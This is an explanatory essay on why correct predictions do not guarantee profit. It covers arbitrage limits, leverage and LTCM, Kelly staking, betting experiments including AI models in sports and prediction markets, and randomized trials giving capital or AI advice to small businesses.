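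The return from holding the asset to the end has now risen from 11% to 31%, but the specialists have 18% less money and must sell some of the asset. If they could have restored their funds to $20 million, the asset's market value would have stayed at $80 million. If they think at the start that there is an even chance the pessimism will deepen, they invest only about $17.4 million at first and keep the rest in reserve.

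Clients react to past returns because they don't know how good each manager is. If they knew that all managers were equally good, they would take a loss to mean only that the opportunity had improved, and would have no reason to leave. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect established funds with long records to keep more of their clients' money after a loss, and to earn more over time, than new funds with the same strategies. Even a very good new manager may have to survive for years before clients will stay with her through a loss.

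The manager could offer to cover her clients' losses to show her confidence. But after a bad year she may not have enough money to make the promise credible, and less able managers could make the same offer and hope to be lucky. Outside investors might also buy at the low price. Shleifer and Vishny accept that this can stabilise a market, but think it is less likely after a very large shock, when most of the specialists who understand the market are already fully invested.

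### When other people's mistakes are the risk

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that a price can stay wrong even if the asset itself carries no risk. In their model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. The first always has a price of 1, but the second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay.

Some of those buyers are noise traders, who misjudge the asset's future price by a random amount. The other investors understand the situation perfectly, but each of them has to sell after one period. They face noise trader risk, the chance that mistaken opinions will become more extreme before they correct. If the noise traders are right on average, the average price of the second asset is

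1 − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the share of investors who are noise traders, σ is the standard deviation of their errors, r is the dividend and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. If half the investors are noise traders, their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, r is 0.05 and γ is 1, the average price is about 0.91. The asset sells for 9% less than an identical stream of dividends, and investors who know this still won't bid the price up to 1. Someone who never had to sell could simply buy the cheaper asset and collect about 5.5% a year in dividends instead of 5%. So in this case patience is worth money even without better information.

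Fama and Milton Friedman had argued that badly mistaken traders lose money and eventually disappear from the market. De Long and colleagues argued that noise traders who are too optimistic can instead earn a higher average return than better-informed investors, because they hold more of the risky asset and so bear more of the risk that noise traders themselves create. A high return is therefore weak evidence of cognitive ability unless one also knows how much risk the trader took.

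### How borrowing shortens the time a trader can wait

A trader who borrows can profit more from a small mispricing, but a smaller fall in price can wipe out the trader's own money. Leverage is the ratio of a trader's total assets to the trader's own money. If several traders each have $100 and buy an asset that falls by 10% before rising to 20% above its original price, their results, ignoring interest, depend only on how much they borrowed.

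| Leverage | Assets bought | Own money left after the 10% fall | Own money after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $90 | $120 |
| 2 | $200 | $80 | $140 |
| 5 | $500 | $50 | $200 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The trader with tenfold leverage made the same correct prediction as the others. She would have finished with $300 if her lender had waited, but after the fall her assets were worth only the $900 she owed. In practice, a lender would probably have demanded more money or sold the assets before then. The next section covers the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to stake, which deals with part of this problem.

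Shleifer and Vishny point out that creditors can be at least as dangerous to a fund as clients who withdraw their money. Some funds bar clients from withdrawing for one to three years, but creditors usually demand repayment as soon as the value of the assets securing a loan falls close to the amount owed. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets similarly notes in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that daily market pricing helps to expose losses early but can leave a heavily indebted firm very little time to find cash.

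### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy individuals. It had an extraordinary reputation for ability. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led the bond arbitrage group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. MacKenzie writes in *Arbitrage* that many considered him the most talented bond trader of his generation. LTCM was also run in part by Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options.

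LTCM often bought one security and sold a similar but more expensive one, expecting the gap between their prices to narrow. For instance, newly issued US government bonds often cost slightly more than nearly identical bonds issued a few months earlier, because the newer bonds are easier to trade. Such gaps are small, so a fund has to borrow heavily to make much money from them.

According to Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, LTCM had about $4.7 billion in capital and assets that peaked at about $125 billion. Its leverage ratio was therefore nearly 27, so a loss of less than 4% of its assets would have wiped out its capital. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that most hedge funds reporting to the US futures regulator had leverage ratios below 2, although at least ten of the larger ones exceeded 10 in September 1998.

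In August 1998, Russia defaulted on some of its debt. MacKenzie argues that leverage made LTCM vulnerable, but that imitation explains why so many prices moved against it at once. LTCM's success had led other firms to copy its trades, so many of them held overlapping positions. When some of these firms lost money in Russia, they sold holdings elsewhere. Those sales widened the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow, which caused more losses and more selling.

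By September, LTCM was close to bankruptcy, and its investors lost almost everything. The Federal Reserve organised a group of major banks to provide new capital and take over most of the fund, but it did not put in public money. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* notes how strange it was that a fund with only about $4.8 billion of equity at the start of the year could seem to threaten the US economy. Borrowing had given LTCM far more influence than its capital alone could have.

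LTCM's able staff may even have made the fund's downfall more likely. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the fund's investors, creditors and trading partners had failed to keep an effective check on it. The staff's reputation seems a plausible reason, since lenders would probably have asked harder questions of a less well-known staff.

The banks wound the fund up by early 2000 and got their money back with a modest profit. This gives some support to the view that LTCM was right but couldn't hold its trades long enough. But the banks took over after prices had moved a long way, so their profit suggests that some of the gaps narrowed from their widest point but doesn't show that LTCM would have made money from the prices at which it first traded.

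A rival view is that LTCM's models were wrong. The fund judged its risks largely from how prices had moved in the past, and counted on gains in some markets to offset losses in others. In 1998, many of its trades lost money at the same time. On this view, LTCM may have been right about where prices would end up, but it badly underestimated how far they could move first. Bruce Jacobs, an investment manager who wrote about the collapse, stressed that with leverage as heavy as LTCM's, even fairly small differences between expectation and outcome mattered.

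MacKenzie's account helps explain how skilled people could have made this mistake. Past prices came mostly from a time when fewer firms held the same trades, so they gave little indication of what would happen when many firms had to sell at once. Further analysis of the same data probably wouldn't have helped, though thinking more carefully about imitators might have.

Being early is hard to distinguish from being wrong in a case like this. Traders who borrow need to predict both where the price will end up and how far it might move against them first, and LTCM got the second wrong. With leverage of 2, a loss equal to 4% of its assets would have cost it only about 8% of its capital, and it could have waited. But it would have made less than a tenth as much from the same trades in its good years.

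## Stake sizing in theory and in laboratory experiments

A trader who is right can be ruined by an impatient lender, but she can also ruin herself by staking too much on each bet. An ordinary run of bad luck can then wipe her out, even when the odds favour her and she has borrowed nothing. If she stakes too little, she earns almost nothing from her ability. Researchers can study how people choose stakes separately from how well they predict by giving them the same amount of money and telling them the odds.

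### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor can stake any fraction f of her money on heads at even odds. A win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so after n flips, 60% of them heads, her starting money has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^(0.6n) × (1 − f)^(0.4n)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives her typical growth rate per flip:

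g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.2. Her money therefore grows fastest in the long run if she stakes a fifth of it on every flip. This rule is called the Kelly criterion after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. At even odds, the Kelly stake as a fraction of the bettor's money is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning.

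At a 20% stake, g is about 0.020, so her money typically grows by 2% a flip. At 50%, g is about −0.034, so it shrinks by a little over 3% a flip and she eventually goes broke, although every bet is in her favour. At that stake she needs about 1.7 wins to make up for each loss, and she averages only 1.5 wins per loss.

The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 flips.

| Stake on each flip | Typical growth per flip | Median final sum | Average final sum |
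|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |
| 50% | −3.3% | less than 1 cent | $65 trillion |

The averages keep rising because they include a tiny chance of an extremely lucky run. A bettor who cared only about the average would stake everything on every flip and almost certainly end with nothing. The Kelly criterion suits someone who wants fast growth in the typical case, so the choice to use it depends on the bettor's goal as well as on mathematics. Staking too much is also worse than staking too little. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps about three-quarters of the growth, while staking double loses all of it.

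For a contract that costs q and pays $1, the Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bettor's money, where p is her estimate of the chance that it pays. In the earlier snow example, the price was 75 cents and the true chance was 78.75%, so the stake is 15%. Her money then typically grows by only 0.4% per bet, even though her edge is 5%. With one such bet a month, she would need about 84 years to turn $1,000 into $50,000, compared with about seven years if her money grew by a steady 5% per bet.

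### Betting on a coin with known odds

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) let 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms, bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of heads. Each player received $25 and had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 flips. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and kept their final balance, up to $250. They learned the size of this cap only if a bet could bring their balance up to it.

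In simulations, a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of the real players did, even though Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with at least $200 as having reached it. Another 28% went bust, which meant finishing with less than $2. The rest ended with $75 on average, and the average payout across all players was $91. The coin landed heads on 59.6% of 7,253 flips, close to the promised rate.

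The average bet looks sensible at 15% of the player's balance, but many players swung between very small and very large bets. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, sometimes on tails. Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Players who often chose tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads, which suggests they thought tails was due. Others increased their bets after losing.

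Because all the players had the same edge and starting money, the large differences in payouts came from staking, betting on tails and luck. The experiment shows that a real edge and some training in finance don't guarantee a profit. It can't show whether cleverer or better-trained people stake better, because Haghani and Dewey didn't measure cognitive ability or compare these players with people who had less training.

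The small sums may explain some of the recklessness. A player can easily accept losing $25 he has just been given, and an all-in bet is more exciting than a $5 one. But he had little reason to hurry, because he had to stay in the room for the full half hour even if he went bust. A quarter of those who answered a question about the coin said they did not believe it had a 60% chance of landing heads, and a 20% stake would have been too high given that belief.

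Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those five did poorly. Language models can describe the formula but often fail to use it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, five times each. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in 7 runs the model wrote code for it and never ran the code when placing bets. In one of those 7, Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

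*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that all six models tested went bankrupt more often when they could choose bets of $5 to $100 than when every bet was $10. When they could choose the bet, they raised the share of their balance at stake by 58% after a loss. The wider range of bets could itself explain some of the extra bankruptcies.

Better staking would not have made the football bettors profitable, however. All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and their probabilities for the bets they placed were less accurate than the bookmakers'. The bookmakers also built a margin of about 5.3% into the odds. A bettor without an edge should stake nothing, and one GPT-5.4 run came close, cutting its bets to pennies after working out that it couldn't beat the market.

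### When the odds are only an estimate

Outside the laboratory, the bettor has to estimate the odds herself, and the Kelly stake is only as good as her estimate. Suppose the coin lands heads 55% of the time, so she has a real edge when she bets on heads. If she believes the chance is 60%, she stakes 20% of her money, twice the correct amount, and typically ends up with about what she started with. If she believes it is 70%, she stakes 40% and typically loses more than 4% a flip.

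Grady and colleagues describe two ways Bill Benter, who built computer models to bet on Hong Kong horse races, dealt with this. He blended his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, which pulled extreme estimates back towards the market, and then staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount. He also limited his bets because large ones would have moved the odds against him.

A forecaster who gives probability x to the event that happens has a logarithmic score of ln x. With no trading costs, a Kelly bettor's average growth rate equals her average logarithmic score minus the market's, so her money grows if she outscores the market on average and shrinks if she scores lower.

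The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. An improper rule can reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The Brier score, the squared penalty from the earlier forecasting example, is also proper. Under it, saying 100% instead of 70% would raise that person's expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

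Under all proper scoring rules, the true probabilities have the best expected score, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier score does when something she called nearly impossible happens. She can therefore score better than the market under one rule and worse under the other, and this matters a great deal for how she should bet.

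### How accuracy turns into profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, looked for a way to bet that makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster scores better than the market. They found one for every proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, she takes a position of 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, where p is her probability and q is the price. If the number is negative, she bets against that outcome. Her expected profit is then

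profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

- The score gap is the forecast's expected score minus the market's. With the Brier score, it equals the squared distance between the price and the true probabilities, minus the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. It is positive when the forecast is closer to the truth.
- The divergence measures how much the forecast disagrees with the market. With the Brier score, it is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, so it is never negative.
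- The liquidity loss is the extra amount she pays because of price impact.

If the divergence covers the liquidity loss, any positive score gap gives the forecaster an expected profit. Gu and colleagues also prove that, apart from changes such as scaling every bet up or down, any other way of betting has an expected loss in some cases where the forecaster has beaten the market on the chosen score.

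Their first example shows how Kelly staking can fail this test. A market has three possible outcomes, and the forecaster has $1.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Spent under Kelly | $0.64 | $0.32 | $0.04 | $1.00 |
| Expected profit under Kelly | −$0.56 | $0 | +$0.28 | −$0.28 |
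| Contracts under the Brier rule | 0.32 against | 0.44 for | 0.12 against | |
| Expected profit under the Brier rule | +$0.224 | $0 | −$0.084 | +$0.14 |

The squared distance from the truth is about 0.918 for the forecast and 0.98 for the price, so the forecaster beats the market on the Brier score by 0.0624. Adding the divergence of 0.0776 to this lead gives her expected profit of $0.14 if her orders don't move the price.

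When there are several outcomes, Kelly staking means dividing all one's money among them in proportion to the forecast. The forecaster therefore spends 64 cents on an outcome that has a 10% chance and 4 cents on the one that will probably happen. Under the Brier rule, her bet depends on the difference between forecast and price. She correctly thinks outcome 1 is less likely than its price implies, so she bets against it.

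Kelly staking fails in this example because the forecaster beats the market only on the Brier score, not on the logarithmic score. She gives a 4% chance to something that happens 80% of the time. The market's 10% is also far off, but it does much better on the logarithmic score. A Kelly bettor who beats the market on that score can't have an expected loss, since her money could not grow in the typical case if it shrank on average. The example is therefore less damaging to Kelly staking than it looks, although in practice a forecaster may not know which score she will beat the market on.

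A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also profit. In another of the paper's examples, two outcomes each cost 50 cents, and the forecaster gives the first a 90% chance when its true chance is 60%. The price is closer to the truth than her estimate, so her score gap is −0.16. Her divergence is 0.32, so her expected profit is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16. To make money on average, she only needs her estimate to be on the same side of the price as the true chance.

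How much she stakes still matters. This bet is the 60% coin again, and a Kelly bettor who believed her chance of winning was 90% would stake 80% of her money on it. Her money would typically shrink by about a quarter with each bet. The theorem does not rule out this mistake. It fixes the relative sizes of her bets but not the share of her money she commits to them, and it covers the expected profit from a bet, not the risk of going broke over a series of them.

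### Ninety-four thousand archived forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested their rule on 94,453 forecasts for events on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets. The forecasts came from 18 AI models by their count, though some of these are the same model with different prompts. They calculated what different ways of betting would have earned, using each event's result and the market price at the time of the forecast. They assumed that the bets would not move prices.

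Five of the 18 models clearly beat the market on the Brier score, and all five made money under the Brier rule. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 38.9% on the money it staked. Claude Fable 5 earned 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.7%. The other 13 were less accurate than the market. Five of these also made money, but only a version of GPT-5.5 did so by a margin unlikely to be luck. Its score gap reduced its return by 15.4 percentage points and its divergence added 32.2, for a return of 16.8%.

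According to the reported differences between strategies, full Kelly staking lost practically all the money for 17 of the 18. It gained more than 1,200% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the margin of error was wide enough to include losing nearly everything.

The comparison is partly unfair. The forecaster divided a fixed budget among all the markets under the Brier rule, so no single loss could do much harm, but under Kelly she bet on one market after another and carried her gains and losses forward. When Gu and colleagues used Kelly-style proportions to divide a fixed budget instead, the best Gemini version still earned about 15%. This return is well below 38.9%, but it suggests that most of the damage came from staking too much at once.

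The Kelly formula printed in the paper may also give stakes that are too large when the forecaster bets against an event. At a price of 90 cents and a forecast of 50%, it gives a stake of four times her money, so she would have to borrow. The correct Kelly stake is 44% of her money. If the simulation followed the printed formula literally, some of the losses came from this error and not from Kelly's rule.

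In a further test, Gu and colleagues created artificial forecasters with the same Brier score but different habits, such as staying close to the market or disagreeing with it boldly. When these forecasters were more accurate than the market, the Brier rule earned between 38% and 49%, depending on their habits. When they were less accurate by the same amount, it lost between 30% and 77%. An average accuracy score is therefore a rough guide to profit even when everyone uses the same betting rule.

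The archive is good evidence that the output of some recent models contained information that prices did not reflect. But the simulation leaves out price impact, so a $1 million bet earns the same percentage as a $1 bet, and the results don't show how much money anyone could have made.

### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

To test whether the rule would still work with fees and thin markets, Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions every two hours. It could sell before an event was settled, so it could profit by predicting price changes without predicting the final result.

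It placed 236 successful orders in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a return of 80% after $26.31 in fees. Only 50.9% of its trades made money, so its profit came from winning more on the good trades than it lost on the bad ones.

One live trade shows how reasoning can produce an edge. The US government had announced a large sale from its emergency oil reserve, and traders expected the reserve's official level on 1 April to fall below 415 million barrels. On 30 March, the agent noticed that the next official report would count the oil as of 7 a.m. on the previous Friday, the same day that the government awarded the first contracts for the sale, so the sale would come too late to appear in that report. The agent bought 81 contracts in the market at 12 cents each, and the next day the report pushed the price up to 87 cents. After earlier bets in the other direction, the agent made $45.65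 on this market from an outlay of about $11.

A few trades like this can dominate a short trial. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The lower figure is a useful warning, but it probably understates the strategy's return. A cheap contract can pay back many times its price but can't lose more than it cost, so excluding equal numbers of the best and worst trades removes more profit than loss.

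Gu and colleagues did not run a control at the same time, using the same model with a different staking rule, so they can't say how much of the profit came from the Brier rule and how much from Gemini's forecasts. They also left out types of market where language models do badly, such as those on whether a public figure will say a certain phrase. That is reasonable for a trader, but it means the result applies only to favourable markets. $200 is also too little to show whether the strategy would work with larger sums.

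Co-author Nicole Kagan works in the research division of Kalshi, which charges fees on trades and would benefit if people believed that good forecasters could make money there. Kagan and her co-authors published the trading history, so others can check the profits, and they warn readers not to treat the trial as trading advice. The trial does show that this agent's edge could survive real fees and prices for a month. Prediction Arena, a live test covered later, offers a broader view of AI agents trading with real money.

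### Trading with tomorrow's front page

In real markets, people have to predict and choose their stakes at the same time. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), by Haghani, White and Bell, describes an experiment that combined both tasks. It tested a remark by the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb that an investor who received the news 24 hours early would go bust within a year.

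In November 2023, 118 young adults took part in a betting experiment, most of them graduate students in finance or business at selective US universities. Each received $50 and saw *Wall Street Journal* front pages from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with stock and bond prices blacked out. For each day, they could bet on whether US shares and 30-year government bonds would rise or fall, at prices from before the news came out and with leverage of up to 50 times in each market. They had 45 minutes and kept their final balance, up to $100.

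The average payout was $51.62, which is statistically no different from breaking even. About 45% of the players lost money, 16% went bust, and 20% reached the maximum. Players were right on 51.5% of their 2,067 trades. They were right on 56.2% of bond trades but 48.2% of share trades, slightly worse than guessing.

The players also sized their bets poorly. On about 30% of the days they traded, they used leverage above 20 times, enough for a 5% move against them to wipe them out. They used more leverage on shares than on bonds, although shares were more volatile and the players were worse at predicting them. They did not bet more on days when they were more likely to be right.

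Calculations by Haghani and colleagues suggest that prediction mattered more than staking, although they conclude that advance news has little value without sensible staking. If the players had made the same predictions with steady leverage of 6 for shares and 8 for bonds, nobody would have gone bust, but the average return would have risen only from 3% to 10%. A player who also followed simple rules for interpreting the news, such as betting against bonds on signs of a stronger economy, would have been right about 60% of the time and multiplied her money by 2.4. Those rules may look better than they are, since the researchers tested them on the same 15 days after seeing the results.

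Five very successful traders also played, including the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major US bank. They were right 63% of the time and finished with an average of 2.3 times their starting money, with a range of 1.2 to 5.6 times. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they seemed confident.

The traders were much better than the students at predicting, although Haghani and colleagues attribute most of the difference in their results to stake sizing. If gains and losses are the same size, being right 63% of the time gives an edge of 26%, compared with 3% for being right 51.5% of the time. The averages are also not quite comparable, because the students' results were capped at twice their starting money. With the same cap, the traders' average would have been roughly 1.6 times their starting money.

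Five people chosen for their success can't show how much experience helps in general. They also played without supervision, though the researchers trusted them not to cheat. They had traded through many of these years and may have remembered how markets reacted to some of the news.

A session of 15 days is too short to tell skill from luck for any one player. The average student made about 18 trades, and a student with a 60% chance of being right on each trade would still have about a one in four chance of being right on half or fewer. The group's figures are also less reliable than 2,067 trades would suggest, because everyone bet on the same 30 price movements. A different choice of days could have changed the hit rate considerably.

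The payout rules may also have encouraged gambling. A player with $50 could lose $50 or gain $50, and if he lost more than he had on a heavily leveraged bet, he did not have to pay the difference. For someone who thought the news was useless, one very large bet was about as good on average as many careful ones and took less time.

Even so, small payments seem to have had some effect. About 1,500 people later played the game online for fun, and 36% of them went bust, compared with 16% of the paid players. The two groups differed in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. If money explains much of the gap, people would probably be more careful with their savings than the paid players were with $50.

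Neither experiment tested whether players could learn to stake better. Haghani and Dewey explained the Kelly criterion to the people who had bet on the coin and felt that these players would then do better in a second game, but did not give them one.

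## Field experiments that hand out money, customers or advice

The coin bettors all started with $25. Real business owners start with very different sums, and those with more may have it because they are better at business. Comparing the profits of rich and poor owners therefore can't show how much the money itself adds.

Suppose a town has 200 shopkeepers, half of them good at business, and the good ones earn $100 a month more than the rest whether or not they have a loan. A bank lends to 80 of the good ones and 20 of the others. The borrowers then earn an average of $60 a month more than the non-borrowers, even though the loans had no effect. If the bank had chosen borrowers at random, about half of each group would have been good at business, and the gap would have been close to zero. Such comparisons can also understate the effect of capital, for instance if rich families set up their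 less talented children in business.

Researchers can hand out money, customers or advice by lottery, but not cognitive ability. Advice comes closest, because it gives the winner the benefit of someone else's thinking. To test whether ability and capital reinforce each other, researchers therefore have to check whether abler winners gain more from the same prize.

### Grants in Sri Lanka and Nigeria

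For *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) held such a lottery among very small firms in Sri Lanka. They gave randomly chosen owners about $100 or $200, either in cash or as stock and equipment, and followed the firms for two years. The sample was 408 firms, according to *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials.

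The grants earned between 4.6% and 5.3% a month after inflation, or 55% to 63% a year, far above market interest rates. De Mel and colleagues examined whether a lack of credit or a fear of risk had kept owners from already making such profitable investments. Fear of risk would have led cautious owners and those with unpredictable sales to leave the best opportunities unused, so the grants should have earned the most for them. Returns did not vary with caution or uncertainty, but they did vary with the household's wealth and the owner's ability. This fits a shortage of credit better, since an able owner from a poor household has good uses for money but little chance of getting any.

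One of their measures of ability was a digit-span test, which counts how many digits a person can repeat from memory. More able owners earned more on the grants. Repeating digits is a small part of cognitive ability, but the score doesn't depend on the owner's profits, whereas Evans and Jovanovic inferred talent for business from earnings.

The effect of a grant varied enormously between firms, and much of the variation had little to do with ability. The characteristics of owners, households and firms explained only part of it. De Mel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about returns may be why so few of the firms borrowed from banks. They found no positive return in firms owned by women, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability.

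If an owner could keep reinvesting at 5% a month, $100 would grow to $1,000 in about four years. Few firms grow this fast. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, notes that almost all firms in developing countries have fewer than ten workers, and the most common size is one. Either returns fall as a firm grows, or owners need the profits to live on. In both cases, able people don't overcome a shortage of capital just by reinvesting, contrary to the most optimistic view of ability.

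McKenzie studied much larger grants, of about $50,000 each, from YouWiN!, a Nigerian government business plan competition. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition*, the organisers drew 729 of the winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. Surveys of the semi-finalists continued for up to five years after they entered, and for up to three years after the winners had received all their money.

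Winners were more likely to start a firm and keep it going, and they had higher sales and profits. McKenzie reports that their chance of having ten or more workers rose by over 20 percentage points. At $50,000 per winner, the programme therefore spent somewhat less than $250,000 for each additional firm of that size.

The losing semi-finalists had not caught up by the end of the surveys, so for at least several years the money did more than speed up what the winners would have achieved anyway. McKenzie registered a longer follow-up that could show whether the losers caught up later. Everyone in the draw had already impressed the judges with a plan, so the result can't show whether $50,000 would have done as much for someone whose plan the judges had rejected.

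### Neighbours who knew whom to fund

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) reports an experiment in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The researchers asked owners of very small businesses to rank their neighbours, then gave $100 grants to a randomly chosen third of the businesses. The study covered 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the edge of the city, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*.

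The average return was 9.4% a month, so $100 added about $9.40 to monthly profits. Among owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third, the return was between 24% and 30%. If the thirds were equal in size, the other two must have averaged between -0.9% and 2.1%. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues could not rule out a return of zero for either group.

This is the most direct test here of whether ability and capital multiply each other's effects. The top-ranked owners gained roughly three times the average from a $100 grant. If good ideas were common and only money was scarce, they should have gained about as much as anyone else. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* calculates that giving the grants to the people their neighbours favoured would have more than tripled the growth in business.

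In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, a separate team (Masetto and Ubfal, 2023) reproduced the main findings and found one small coding error that did not change the conclusions. The findings also held when they treated extreme values differently and when they divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds.

Neighbours may rank someone highly for reasons other than her reasoning ability, though. They may know that one tailor is clever, and that another has a broken sewing machine and a queue of customers. Both would gain a lot from $100, but only the first because of her cognitive ability. The experiment shows that some people can do much more with capital than others, and that their neighbours can tell in advance who they are. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to cognitive ability. The digit-span result from Sri Lanka is some evidence that cognitive ability contributes,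 since digit span doesn't measure a business's equipment or demand.

The rankings also became less accurate when Hussam and colleagues told half the respondents that their answers would influence who received grants, because those respondents distorted their reports to favour friends and family. Simple incentives for honesty corrected much of this distortion. Shleifer and Vishny's fund clients had a related problem, because they couldn't tell a good manager from a lucky one. In Amravati, some people could recognise ability, but a lender would have needed to give them a reason to tell the truth. Researchers in Ghana are trying to collect similar information from business owners who meet through support programmes. *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports early evidence that this information may help direct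 grants and training.

### Export orders for Egyptian rug makers

For *Exporting and Firm Performance*, Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017) worked with a US charity and an Egyptian carpet firm to offer export orders to randomly chosen rug makers in the town of Fowa. The sample was 219 producers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exporting*.

A lottery decided which makers were offered the chance to sell to foreign buyers. Those who received the offer reported profits 16% to 26% higher than the others. Because the offers were random, the two groups were about equally able at the start, so the gain came from access to foreign buyers. That gain includes the effect of any skills the makers learned along the way.

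Their output per hour fell while the quality of their rugs rose a great deal. This could just mean that foreign buyers ordered finer rugs, which take longer to weave. To find out whether the makers had also become better at weaving, Atkin and colleagues asked both groups to make an identical rug for the domestic market, with the same materials and equipment. The exporters' rugs were better and took no longer to make. The exporters' quality had also improved gradually, and most in the respects on which they had received advice.

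So access to customers increased ability, in the narrow sense of craft skill. This makes it harder to separate the effects of ability and market access on a person's success, because a maker who is skilled today may owe the skill to orders she won years ago. A maker who lost the export orders would presumably keep the skill measured by the test rug, but the experiment doesn't show whether buyers in Egypt would pay enough for better rugs to keep her profits up.

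### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave 322 business owners in Kenya access to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and sent another 318 owners links to ordinary business guides. Owners wrote to the adviser on WhatsApp, and it replied with three to five suggestions, which they could ask more about. The researchers instructed the model to tailor its advice to Kenyan owners with limited resources and to avoid costly solutions. Most of the owners ran shops, farms, food stalls and similar businesses, and their average profit before the trial was 19,550 shillings a month, roughly $140.

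The researchers surveyed sales and profits three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards, between June and October 2023. In the later surveys, average monthly profits were 25,987 shillings with the adviser and 25,699 without it, a difference of about 1%. Profits varied so much between owners that a true average gain of several percent could have gone undetected.

The average combines different results for owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the trial and those whose businesses had been doing worse. The table shows the effects from Otis and colleagues' published paper and the p-values from its appendix. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser made no difference.

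| Owners | Effect on sales and profits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none detected | 0.32 |
| Weaker half before the trial | nearly 10% worse | less than 0.01 |
| Stronger half before the trial | possibly over 15% better | 0.07 |
| Difference between the halves | over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 |

The harm to the weaker half is therefore better established than the benefit to the stronger half. The difference in effect between the two halves also remains statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

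The stronger and weaker halves of the owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, though the weaker owners sent slightly more messages. Otis and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed in which suggestions they chose to follow. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and having the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners who had the adviser described less common and more specific changes. One poultry keeper bought the chicks that the adviser recommended and began selling chicks for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. Another owner asked how to keep working during power cuts and started using solar power.

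On this account, advice of mixed quality most helps people who can already tell good advice from bad. This is plausible, but discounts can't be the whole explanation. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of the stronger half mentioned discounts or advertising, a higher share than in the weaker half, and this doesn't seem to have held them back.

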